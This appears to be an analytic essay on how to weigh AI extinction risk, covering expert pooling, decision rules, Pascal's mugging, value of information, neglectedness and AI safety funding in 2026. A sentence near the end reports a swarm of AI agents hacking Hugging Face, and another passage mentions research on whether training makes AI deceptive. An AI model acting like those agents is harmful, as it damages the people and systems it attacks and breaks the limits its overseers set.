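| Yager's | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Both rules give a Belief far below what either expert said because they assume that each expert has separate evidence against catastrophe, which makes a stronger case when combined. But AI experts have mostly seen the same evidence. For that situation, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a form of geometric averaging, which would give about 17% here.

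The result also depends on what the experts meant. If the first expert's remaining 85% and the second's remaining 80% stand for ignorance, the combined Belief is 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1. An analyst who heard only "15%" and "20%" could therefore report a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32.

Dempster's rule can give absurd answers when experts disagree sharply. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The rule discards everything they disagree about, so the combined probability of a tumour is 100%.

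Lohn concedes that the "strange and varied outcomes" of the different techniques are an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and that they might estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice. He mainly wants to communicate the uncertainty better, but that may not work. A minister who hears that extinction has a Plausibility of 0.997 could easily mistake it for a forecast, when it mostly reflects how little anyone knows.

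His practical advice doesn't depend on any of these formulas. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe happening. The answers would at least help them tell an expert who has studied the question for years from one who has guessed.

### Choosing with a range

A government that accepts a range of probabilities still has to decide what to do. Suppose it thinks the risk of extinction is either 0.1% or 20%, and is considering the ban that would halve the risk but lead to 100 million deaths.

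| | Expected deaths without the ban | Expected deaths with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| If the risk is 0.1% | 8 million | 104 million |
| If the risk is 20% | 1.6 billion | 900 million |
| Average, with the lower risk nine times as likely | 167 million | 184 million |

With the weights in the last row, the average risk is 2.1%, and the government should reject the ban. If it weights the two figures equally, the average is about 10%, and it should adopt the ban. Averaging therefore brings back a single probability, and the government may find the weights behind it just as hard to justify. Elga makes a similar complaint about always using the midpoint of a range. It is strange for evidence too thin to support one exact probability to support one exact price for a bet.

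A more cautious rule is to compare the worst expected result of each option and choose the least bad. This rule favors the ban however unlikely the government thinks the 20% figure is, because 900 million expected deaths is better than 1.6 billion. The rule resembles strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty.

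The worst-case rule gives a lot of power to whoever makes the highest estimate. One remedy, which Elga attributes to Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, is to consider only probabilities that are reliable enough. For AI, people would then argue about which estimates qualify.

Precautions such as a ban also have worst cases. A ban might push research towards developers with weaker safeguards. If it could raise a 20% risk to 25%, its worst expected result would be 2.1 billion deaths, including those from delayed medicines, and we would reject it under the same rule. A ban might also delay an AI system that could have stopped a pandemic. Guarding against the worst case is a clear guide only when one option is much less dangerous than the other, and people disagree about whether restricting AI is much less dangerous than not restricting it.

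The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which says roughly that a choice is acceptable if it is the best one under at least one probability in the range. Here the rule would allow the government either to adopt the ban or to reject it. That is fair to the evidence but gives little help to the minister who has to decide.

### Can such numbers justify restrictions?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base restrictions on these estimates at all. In AI as Normal Technology, they accept that researchers and companies may find the forecasts useful. But a government has to justify its use of power to the people it restricts, and in a liberal democracy it should not limit their freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would burden people who may reasonably doubt the danger.

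Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they discuss why the estimates might be too high but deliberately leave out most reasons they might be too low.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that the risk cannot be usefully quantified. It relies on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. In 1662 John Graunt used London's death records to calculate that about 36 in 100 children died before age six, and anyone could check his calculation. But if someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 30%, no outcome would prove her wrong, because even survival is compatible with a 30% chance of extinction.

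According to the essay, researchers can test narrower claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes an AI deceptive, but no tested model connects such findings to a probability of extinction. It also notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches, set limits on observable harms, and start with cheap, easily reversed measures.

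This is good advice, but following it still requires a judgement about how likely the danger is. Governments prepare for pandemics and not for alien invasions because they think pandemics are more likely. A measure is cheap only in comparison with what it might prevent. Leaving out the number gives the judgement no better support and makes it harder for others to challenge.

The same applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the existential risk. The claim is a probability judgement in words, about an event for which they say nobody has adequate evidence. A reader commenting under their essay objects that if no one can estimate the risk, no one can be confident that leaving AI unrestricted is safe.

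Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter asks why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. A requirement to report serious accidents might do good in both cases. But a policy can do some good when the risk is high and still be far too weak. If the risk were 20%, accident reports alone would probably not be enough.

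Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the burden of proof still falls on those who want to restrict other people, but governments don't always place it there. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while a publisher doesn't have to show that a book is harmless. Those who think AI is more like a medicine can also apply the argument about legitimacy to developers, since the public has not agreed to bear the risk and reasonable people can reject the belief that it is tiny. The unreliability of the estimates is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't settle whether developers should have to prove their systems safe or governments should have to prove them dangerous.

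## How should a small probability of an enormous loss be weighed?

An expected loss depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability, and people disagree about the size even more than about the probability. Extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive. It would also prevent all future human lives, and counting those can make the loss a million times larger.

### Present and future lives

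In 2013 Bostrom estimated that 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth if the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century. He gave far larger figures for a future in which humanity spreads through space or runs minds on computers. Even on the lowest figure, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation, compared with 80 if only people now alive count.

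Kent makes a similar comparison for particle colliders. A limit of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of accidentally destroying the Earth allows about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive, but very roughly 10 trillion if future people count too.

Part of this dispute is moral, and learning more about AI won't settle that part. Someone who never exists cannot miss anything, so some philosophers think preventing a life is not a loss in the way that ending one is. Others think a long and happy future is worth protecting no matter who lives in it.

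The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the larger figures are too high even if future lives count in full. Averting one catastrophe doesn't guarantee humanity a billion years, because people would still face later dangers. The table keeps Bostrom's assumptions but adds a constant risk of extinction in each century.

| Risk of extinction per century | Average number of centuries still to come | Future lives |
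|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 10 million billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.3 million | 6.3 million billion |
| 0.1% | 999 | 999 billion |
| 1% | 99 | 99 billion |
| 10% | 9 | 9 billion |

Suppose the risk is the same in every century, and a policy removes all of it for this century only. Humanity is then certain to survive this century, and afterwards has the same prospects as before. The policy adds one century to humanity's expected future, or a billion lives on Bostrom's assumptions, whether the risk it removed was 1% or 50%.

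The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall later, perhaps because a superintelligence under human control would protect people from other threats. If the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's risk gains about 100 centuries, which is a lot but only a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's 10 million. Preserving most of the future lives Bostrom counts would require the risk to fall to around 1 in 10 million per century and stay there for millions of years, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has good grounds to expect this. He also questions the assumption that the population will stay near the number the planet can support. Birth rates in many countries are already too low to keep their populations from shrinking.

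These objections don't affect the 8 billion people now alive. A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among them alone.

### When can we ignore a risk?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors already apply this principle when they test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

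Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in Nature, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI causes today. He takes no side on how large the risk is. He objects that the editors dismissed leading scientists' concerns but lacked the expertise to be as certain as they should be when the possible loss is so large. He would ask any expert who dismisses the danger how likely they are to be wrong, which is the problem of argument error again.

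Price uses commercial aviation as a rough benchmark. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so about one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the whole species. Every estimate of AI risk in the surveys is far higher, including the superforecasters' 0.38%.

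Price's own principle, though, implies that the limit for AI should be much lower than the limit for a plane. If a typical accident kills 150 people, a flight has an expected loss of 0.000015 deaths. For an AI system to have the same expected loss, its chance of killing everyone would have to be about 1 in 500 trillion. Nobody could show that any new technology is that safe. The comparison also leaves out the benefits. People accept the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere, and they might accept a somewhat higher risk for a cure for cancer.

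The principle works better for deciding what to investigate than for deciding what to forbid. Doctors test everyone with chest pain but operate on only some of them. But investigation takes resources too, and if the threshold for investigating keeps falling as the possible loss grows, anyone can meet it by describing a large enough disaster.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In a version that Bostrom published two years later, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however small a probability he assigns to the promise being kept, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for it. If Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, the mugger can offer 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, for an expected gain of 100 days.

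It seems obvious that Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is hard to find a rule that lets him do so without leading to bad choices in other cases. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why with a story about someone on their deathbed. God gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to exchange it for a ticket with ten times as many years and a very slightly lower chance of working, and he repeats the offer for each new ticket.

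| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like a good one, but after 50,000 of them she will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

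- **Recklessness.** It recommends giving up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough gain, however tiny the chance. She takes all the trades.
- **Timidity.** It sometimes allows a person to refuse any increase in the prize, however enormous, to avoid a very slight fall in the chance of winning. She stops somewhere, though the next trade is just like the ones before it.
- **Non-transitivity.** It can rank each ticket above the one before without ranking the last above the first. If she actually prefers the first ticket to the last, the devil can charge her a small fee for every trade and lead her round in a circle.

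Ordinary expected value reasoning is reckless if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Bostrom's argument about future lives leads toward such recklessness because it assumes that twice as many good lives are twice as valuable.

### The case for accepting recklessness

Few philosophers like recklessness, but Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting it is worse. He uses "fanaticism" to mean nearly the same thing. He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy people live in the far future. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the malaria charity, but he points out that intuitions about small probabilities are often poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false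 match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

His main argument is about people who refuse such gambles. If they refuse because they ignore every chance below one in a million, they must prefer a chance just above one in a million of saving a single life to a chance just below it of saving everyone on Earth. In practice, nobody can measure such a probability finely enough to know which side of the line it is on.

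They could instead hold that value has an upper limit, so that extra lives add less and less as the total approaches it. But then the value of saving a life today depends on how many good lives there have already been. A donor choosing between two charities might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, although neither charity can affect them. Wilkinson argues that everyone who rejects recklessness faces this problem or a worse one, and defends the argument against later criticism in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

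The Egyptian case is strange, but recklessness also has strange results. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite benefit. If she applied this consistently, she would put a remote chance of creating heaven ahead of reducing AI risk.

### The case for ignoring tiny chances

The philosopher Bradley Monton draws the opposite conclusion. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise they will sometimes give up everything they have for bets they will almost certainly lose.

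A standard defence of expected value is that following it gives good results on average over a long enough series of bets. Monton replies that people live only once, and a life is far too short for a one-in-a-quadrillion bet to succeed. Wilkinson accepts that this reply has some force for selfish choices, but thinks it has less for moral ones, because many people make moral choices, and across enough of them even the least likely bets will sometimes succeed.

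Wilkinson's reply works only if the bets are largely independent. A thousand donors who fund a thousand unrelated medical projects can expect a few successes between them. If they all pay for research on the same AI catastrophe, they are mostly betting on one event, which will not be repeated enough times for the results to approach the average.

Monton's rule also has a practical difficulty, because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. A 5% chance of catastrophe is well above any sensible cut-off. But an analyst could divide it into 100,000 equally likely scenarios, each with its own date, company and type of failure. Each scenario would have a 1 in 2 million chance, so someone who ignored anything below 1 in a million would ignore them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, thinks rules of this kind can't avoid depending on how outcomes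 are described.

Beckstead and Thomas describe, but don't endorse, a repair that ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the two ends whose combined probability is below the cut-off. However finely the analyst divides the 5% into scenarios, they all rank near the bottom and still add up to 5%, so the rule doesn't ignore the catastrophe. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the approach, including this one, leads to either reckless choices or circular preferences. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists further objections, including that such a rule can't guide a choice between two options when everything that matters is below the cut-off.

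Every option therefore gives unacceptable results in some extreme cases. That is a good reason not to base a policy on a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, but it matters for AI only if the probabilities involved are close to that small.

### Is AI risk a case of Pascal's mugging?

Price thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI because people's estimates of the risk are far from tiny. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* similarly criticizes how people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. People buy insurance against losses much less likely than a 5% risk of extinction.

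But the probability that AI causes a catastrophe is different from the probability that a particular action prevents it. According to an online summary of her work, the philosopher Petra Kosonen thinks spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. The table combines her figure with a 5% risk and includes only people now alive, on the assumption that every dollar does equal good.

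| Event | Probability | Expected deaths, or lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 5% | 400 million deaths |
| $1 billion of spending prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 lives saved |
| A gift of $12,500 prevents it | 1 in 8 billion | 1 life saved |

A government deciding whether to regulate AI is mainly concerned with probabilities like the one in the top row, and it can't dismiss a 5% risk as a case of Pascal's mugging. The donor in the bottom row is more like Pascal, because she will almost certainly save nobody even though she saves one life in expectation.

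This doesn't mean she should keep her money. On a short drive, a seat belt has perhaps a one-in-several-million chance of saving the driver's life, and few people think wearing one is fanatical. Small contributions can also add up to a large effect, and Kosonen argues that people acting together have a reasonable chance of preventing extinction. The donor's gift still counts under the repaired version of Monton's rule. The probability of extinction is about 5% whether or not she gives, which is above the cut-off, and her gift lowers it very slightly. She would disregard this effect only if she applied the cut-off to her own chance of making the difference.

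The donor still has to compare the gift with other uses of the money. Wilkinson cites an estimate by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that preventing a child's death from malaria cost about $3,710. At $12,500 per life, AI safety would be more than three times as expensive. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count, the cost falls to about one cent per life. With a constant 10% risk of extinction per century, the cost is about $6,000 per life, and preventing malaria deaths is still the better choice. The size of the loss therefore matters much more to this donor than whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

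Seat belts also have decades of crash data, while the 1 in 100,000 is an untested judgement. Safety research could increase the danger, for example by making powerful systems easier to sell. If $1 billion lowered the risk by 1 in 100,000 in one way and raised it by 0.9 in 100,000 in another, the net gain would be 8,000 lives, at $125,000 each. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, uses expected utility itself to distinguish the mugger from people who want to protect the long-term future. He says there are good arguments that paying the mugger doesn't have the higher expected utility.

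### Karnofsky's adjustment

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky argued on GiveWell's blog that donors shouldn't take such estimates literally, even when they are unbiased. A rough calculation that rates a project 100 times as good as usual is more likely to contain a large error than one that rates it average. He recommended combining the calculation with a prior, which is what the donor would expect of such a project before seeing the calculation.

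If the prior and the estimate both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the adjusted value is an average that gives more weight to whichever is more precise:

adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and x and e are the estimate and its standard deviation. Suppose the donor's prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a calculation gives an estimate of 100 with a standard deviation of 50. The adjusted value is (1 + 100/2,500) ÷ (1 + 1/2,500), or about 1.04, which is only slightly above the prior mean.

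This adjustment also deals with the mugger. If he raises his offer from 100 to 1,000 and its uncertainty grows in proportion, to 500, the adjusted value falls to 1.004. People had suggested something similar when Yudkowsky first posed the problem. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* quotes a 2007 comment in which the economist Robin Hanson mentions proposals to give a low prior probability to situations where many people get hurt.

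The result depends heavily on the prior, however. With the same estimate of 100, a prior standard deviation of 10 gives an adjusted value of 4.8, and one of 50 gives 50.5. The prior's shape also matters. In Karnofsky's example, a true value of 100 is 99 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal curve, the probability of that is far below 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰, so the donor was practically certain from the start that no project could be so good.

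The international campaign against smallpox cost about $300 million and has saved tens of millions of lives, which makes it hundreds of times as cost-effective as GiveWell estimates malaria programs to be. If a donor instead thinks that one project in 100 has a value of 100 and the rest have a value of 1, the same calculation raises her expected value for a project from about 2 to 7.6.

The donor also has to decide which projects to base her prior on. Ordinary charities suggest a narrow prior, while vaccines and nuclear arms control suggest a much wider one. This is the reference class problem again, applied to actions instead of disasters. The adjustment concerns the value of a project, so lowering her estimate of a particular grant's value doesn't by itself give her a reason to lower her estimate of the risk from AI.

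### Kent's conditions

Kent criticised the collider physicists for neglecting the size of the loss, but he also worries about giving it too much weight. He says that before we let an expected loss influence us much, we need to be confident of a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the impact. We also need, he adds, to survey other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is at least as high.

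The mugger's offer fails on every count. Pascal has no evidence that the probability of the mugger keeping his promise is above any particular level, and the mugger can raise the reward as often as he likes. Anyone else could make the same promise, and a rival could offer Pascal a larger reward for refusing the mugger.

Kent applies the test to an idea of his own. He thinks physicists may find laws beyond quantum theory that allow much more powerful computers, and that people should try to discover them before AI systems do. He gives a 10% chance that such laws permit new kinds of measurement, a 4% chance that these would make computers much more powerful in theory, and a 1% chance that they would do so in the medium term. He thinks the research would be worth supporting even if his figures were a thousand times too high, unless avoiding Pascal's mugging requires discounting the stakes very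 heavily. He says he doesn't know whether the idea would stay near the top of a list that included the known existential risks.

Superintelligence does better than the mugger, but it doesn't clearly pass. The superforecasters' 0.38% is an estimate, not a lower bound, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that anyone can justify such a bound. The impact has a clear upper limit of 8 billion deaths if only present people count, but no agreed limit if future people do. As for rival risks, 0.38% is about 50 times the 0.007% chance of extinction by 2100 that the record of mammal species suggests. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are closer competitors, and a donor would have to compare how much her money could reduce each risk.

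## Why might a neglected risk deserve more study than its probability suggests?

A government or donor may do more good by funding research on a less probable danger if nobody knows that danger's probability well, if few other people are working on it, or if scientists have avoided it for fear of ridicule. These reasons are independent, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

### Paying to find out

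Suppose a government is unsure how likely a new technology is to cause a disaster. It sees a 1 in 10 chance that the risk is 10% and a 9 in 10 chance that it is 0.01%, so the average is about 1%. A disaster would cost $1,000 billion. A safety measure would cost $20 billion and halve the risk.

| | Net gain if the risk is 10% | Net gain if the risk is 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the measure now | 30 | −19.95 | −15 |
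| Learn the risk, then decide | 30 | 0 | 3 |

The measure would prevent an average loss of only about 5, so the government shouldn't pay 20 for it today. If the government could learn the true risk first, it would adopt the measure only when the risk was 10%. It would then gain 30 in one case out of ten, or 3 on average. Research that revealed the risk would therefore be worth up to 3.

Decision theorists call this figure the value of information. (The 2023 study of sceptical and worried forecasters used the same term for a quantity that counts only changes in belief.) It depends on how uncertain the risk is as well as on its average. If the government knew for certain that the risk was 3%, the measure would prevent a loss of 15, less than its cost of 20. Research would then be worth nothing because it couldn't change the decision. An uncertain risk averaging 1% can therefore deserve more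 study than a well-understood risk of 3%.

Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, makes a similar point without the arithmetic. Investigating an idea that proves fruitless wastes a little time and money, but dismissing a real danger may be disastrous.

Research on superintelligence won't reveal the true risk, though, and a single study has to be quite accurate to be worth anything. In the example, the government should adopt the measure only if it thinks the higher risk is at least 40% likely. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, a warning from it would raise the probability of the higher risk from 10% to only 31%. The government would then do nothing whatever the study found, so the study would be worthless. With 90% accuracy, a warning would raise the probability to 50%, and the study would be worth about 0.9.

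Two of the weaker studies can be useful together. If their errors are independent and both give a warning, the probability rises to 64%, and the pair is worth about 1.2. This matters for AI because most single findings are weak. Even the best crux in the 2023 study would have removed less than a tenth of the median participant's uncertainty. A funder who required each project to be able to change a decision on its own might reject all of them.

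Research is worth less if its answer might come too late to act on. If there is a 1 in 5 chance of that, perfect research is worth 2.4 instead of 3. The example also gives no reason to postpone cheap measures, since the measure would be worth adopting at once if it cost 4.

A harder problem is that anyone can invent a danger whose probability is uncertain. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the risk is 10%, instead of a 1 in 10 chance, perfect research would be worth only 0.003. Complete answers to a thousand such questions would together be worth no more than the answer to the original one. A funder can afford to spend very little on each at first, and should save larger sums for the few that still seem plausible afterwards. Price and his colleagues took roughly this approach when they sought money for research on extreme risks. They wanted to start by considering a wide range of possibilities,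 and accepted that many would turn out to be negligible.

Initial study has not shown the risk from superintelligence to be negligible. Superforecasters who spent months on it still put the chance of extinction at 0.38%, which is low but far above one in a million.

Early research can also train people whose skills turn out to be useful later. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work. He was a bit sceptical of its interest in AI risk when he joined more than a decade ago, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The organisation nevertheless helped to start Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood was one of the two main groups that OpenAI brought in afterwards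 to investigate, and the week of the attack would hardly have been long enough to train people for that work.

### Why early money goes further

Extra money usually achieves less as a field grows, because the first researchers can take the easiest and most useful projects. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of total spending brings the same benefit. Going from $1 million to $2 million then helps as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, at a thousandth of the cost. On this assumption, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the importance of the problem divided by the money already spent on it.

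Suppose one problem has received $1 billion, and another, a hundredth as important, has received $1 million. An extra dollar does 10 times as much good on the neglected problem (1/100 ÷ 1/1,000). But once the neglected problem has received another $9 million, an extra dollar does the same good on either one.

Effective altruists, who try to direct donations to where they do the most good, build this idea into their rankings. As Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, describe, they typically rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Written out in full, the three factors are

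good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (percentage solved per 1% more resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar).

The essay *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that this is true by definition, because the units cancel whatever the problem is like, so it can't be used to predict the value of future work. Neglected problems rank higher only if the middle factor, tractability, stays roughly the same as funding grows, which is again the logarithmic assumption.

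Owen Cotton-Barratt gave an argument for that assumption in 2014. He considered problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they don't know even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or a superintelligence. In his model, each problem has a threshold. People solve it completely when their total spending reaches the threshold, and get nothing before then. Since nobody knows the threshold, a reasonable person will spread her belief fairly evenly over several powers of ten. If the lowest plausible threshold is x and the highest is y, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

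ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

Suppose x is $10 million and y is $100 billion. Going from x to y takes four tenfold increases in spending, so each one adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. An extra $1 million adds 0.11 points if people have already spent $100 million, but only 0.0011 points if they have spent $10 billion.

This somewhat overstates the advantage of neglect, because people also learn from failure. Someone who has spent $10 billion without success knows that the threshold is higher than that, which makes each of the remaining possibilities more likely. After this correction, their next $1 million has about a 0.0043% chance of succeeding, compared with 0.14% for someone who has spent only $100 million. The next $1 million is then about 33 times as likely to solve the more neglected problem, instead of 100 times. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt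 extended the argument from single problems to research fields, which contain many problems.

He also described cases where the assumption fails. Some problems include a large, predictable task that people have to finish regardless. If a project needs a $1 billion telescope, the first $100 million achieves nothing by itself. Other problems have a known but slow solution, so the chance of success jumps when spending approaches the cost of that solution. One part of a problem may contain nearly all the difficulty, which makes progress on the other parts misleading. Some problems can't be solved however much people spend.

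The main objection to favouring neglected problems is that other people may have left a problem alone because they can see that it is hopeless or isn't real. A 90% chance of either would cancel the tenfold advantage in the example. Karnofsky's adjustment for rough calculations is another reason to distrust the tenfold figure.

Neglect of a risk is better evidence that the risk is small if people examined it before dismissing it. If a hundred investors decline to fund a perpetual motion machine, their refusal is good evidence that it won't work if they studied the plans, but not if they never read them. People can also neglect a problem for reasons unrelated to how serious it is. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote the argument that extinction risks are market failures, because a person who pays to reduce them gets no noticeable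 benefit.

### When looking costs a reputation

Scientists may also avoid a topic because the topic itself is embarrassing. Price calls this a reputation trap. Anyone who takes the topic seriously loses standing, so most scientists keep away, and few people read the results of those who study it anyway.

His example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can produce useful heat near room temperature. Two chemists announced it in 1989, other laboratories failed to reproduce it, and it became a standard example of bad science. Price accepts that cold fusion was always unlikely, but he objects that scientists ignored later reports of success because they considered it pseudoscience, and they considered it pseudoscience because the early attempts to reproduce it had failed. He thinks those failures should have been a provisional reason for doubt, but the topic's reputation kept scientists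 from reconsidering.

AI risk once had a similar problem. In 2012, Price was planning what became Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn. When Price said that some of their topics seemed "a bit flakey", Rees replied that this was why the project mattered. They hoped that Cambridge's reputation would make the topics respectable enough for people to find out which ones deserved attention. At a workshop in 2017, the centre still included AI risk among its "maverick" subjects, alongside cold fusion.

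In 2020 Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested several reasons, including that science fiction had first popularized the idea, which put some academics off. They also noted that computer scientists didn't usually write about the possible harms of their own work.

When something keeps people from looking for a danger, their failure to find it is little evidence that it doesn't exist. But the neglect isn't evidence that the danger is real, since supporters of a perpetual motion machine can also complain that scientists refuse to look.

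Price's own experience shows that this reasoning gives little protection against error. In 2015 he wrote hopefully about Andrea Rossi, an engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor. Price bet on Rossi and on a second company, Brillouin Energy. He lost in 2019, when three physicists judged that neither had shown its effect was probably real. A team funded by Google also looked for the excess heat and did not find it.

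Price replies that he was asking people to investigate cold fusion, which is worth doing even if the chance that it works is far below 50%, and he suggested that 5% would be enough. When the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to assess the evidence in 2004, one found it completely convincing and about a third found it at least partly convincing. Price still expects the field to become respectable, and *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2025) again uses cold fusion as a case study of how scientists exclude ideas.

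The reply is fair, but it depends on who supplies the 5% figure. Price concedes that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded, and that reputation traps help ordinary science by letting researchers get on with their work. An outsider who can't judge the physics has to decide whether the reviewers who were convinced had seen good evidence or were too easily convinced.

A reputation trap also leaves the people inside it with fewer critics to correct them. One of the effective altruists whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed said that "everybody is self-taught", though he thought people had largely made up for it. Even careful amateurs need outside checks. In 2012 the charity adviser Giving What We Can revised its estimate of the value of deworming pills after outside reviewers found significant errors in the figures behind it. Medical researchers had a reason to look at deworming,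 but if outsiders avoid a topic altogether, similar errors can last much longer. In a field that people chose because of its danger, those errors probably tend to exaggerate the danger.

The trap has largely disappeared for AI risk. In 2024 Price pointed out that those raising the concern included Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist who had given the BBC's Reith Lectures. The trap helps to explain why the early literature was so thin, but it is no longer a good excuse for weak evidence. There may even be some pressure in the opposite direction, since a researcher at an organisation that exists to reduce the danger might find it awkward to conclude that the danger is negligible.

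### How neglected is the risk in 2026?

Funding for AI safety has grown very quickly. The table shows how much Coefficient Giving has committed to biosecurity and to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026).

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
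| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

It committed about as much to AI safety in August 2026 as in all of 2025. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, a record at the time.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from about $570 million in 2025. These totals are rough because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and some grants are never published. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

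By one count, organisations working on AI safety had about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. This count leaves out many academics but includes some people who work on AI ethics more broadly. The number is probably much higher now, since training fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes in 2026, though not all of them will stay in the field. Papers are harder to count. As Critch and Krueger explain, most research relevant to existential safety also applies to smaller problems, and authors tend to present it as work on those problems, so a search for "existential risk" would miss it.

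Whether all this still amounts to neglect depends on what it is compared with. Taillandier and colleagues describe a similar dispute about medicine. Specialists use the term "neglected tropical diseases" for illnesses that get less attention than HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. One effective altruist's analysis counted malaria as neglected too, because it was still underfunded compared with other diseases.

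The argument from diminishing returns depends on how much people have spent on AI safety, not on how that compares with spending on AI development. The largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres, or more than $100 for every dollar in Manifund's list. But a bridge also costs far more to build than to inspect, and that doesn't show that it needs more inspectors. The ratio matters mainly because faster development leaves less time for safety research.

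AI safety is becoming less neglected every month as the total spent on it grows. Coefficient will have committed about $1.5 billion from 2024 to 2026, two thirds of it in 2026. If, for illustration, it had spent $500 million before 2024, its running total would double during 2026, from about $1 billion to $2 billion. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar would do about half as much good at the end of the year as at the start.

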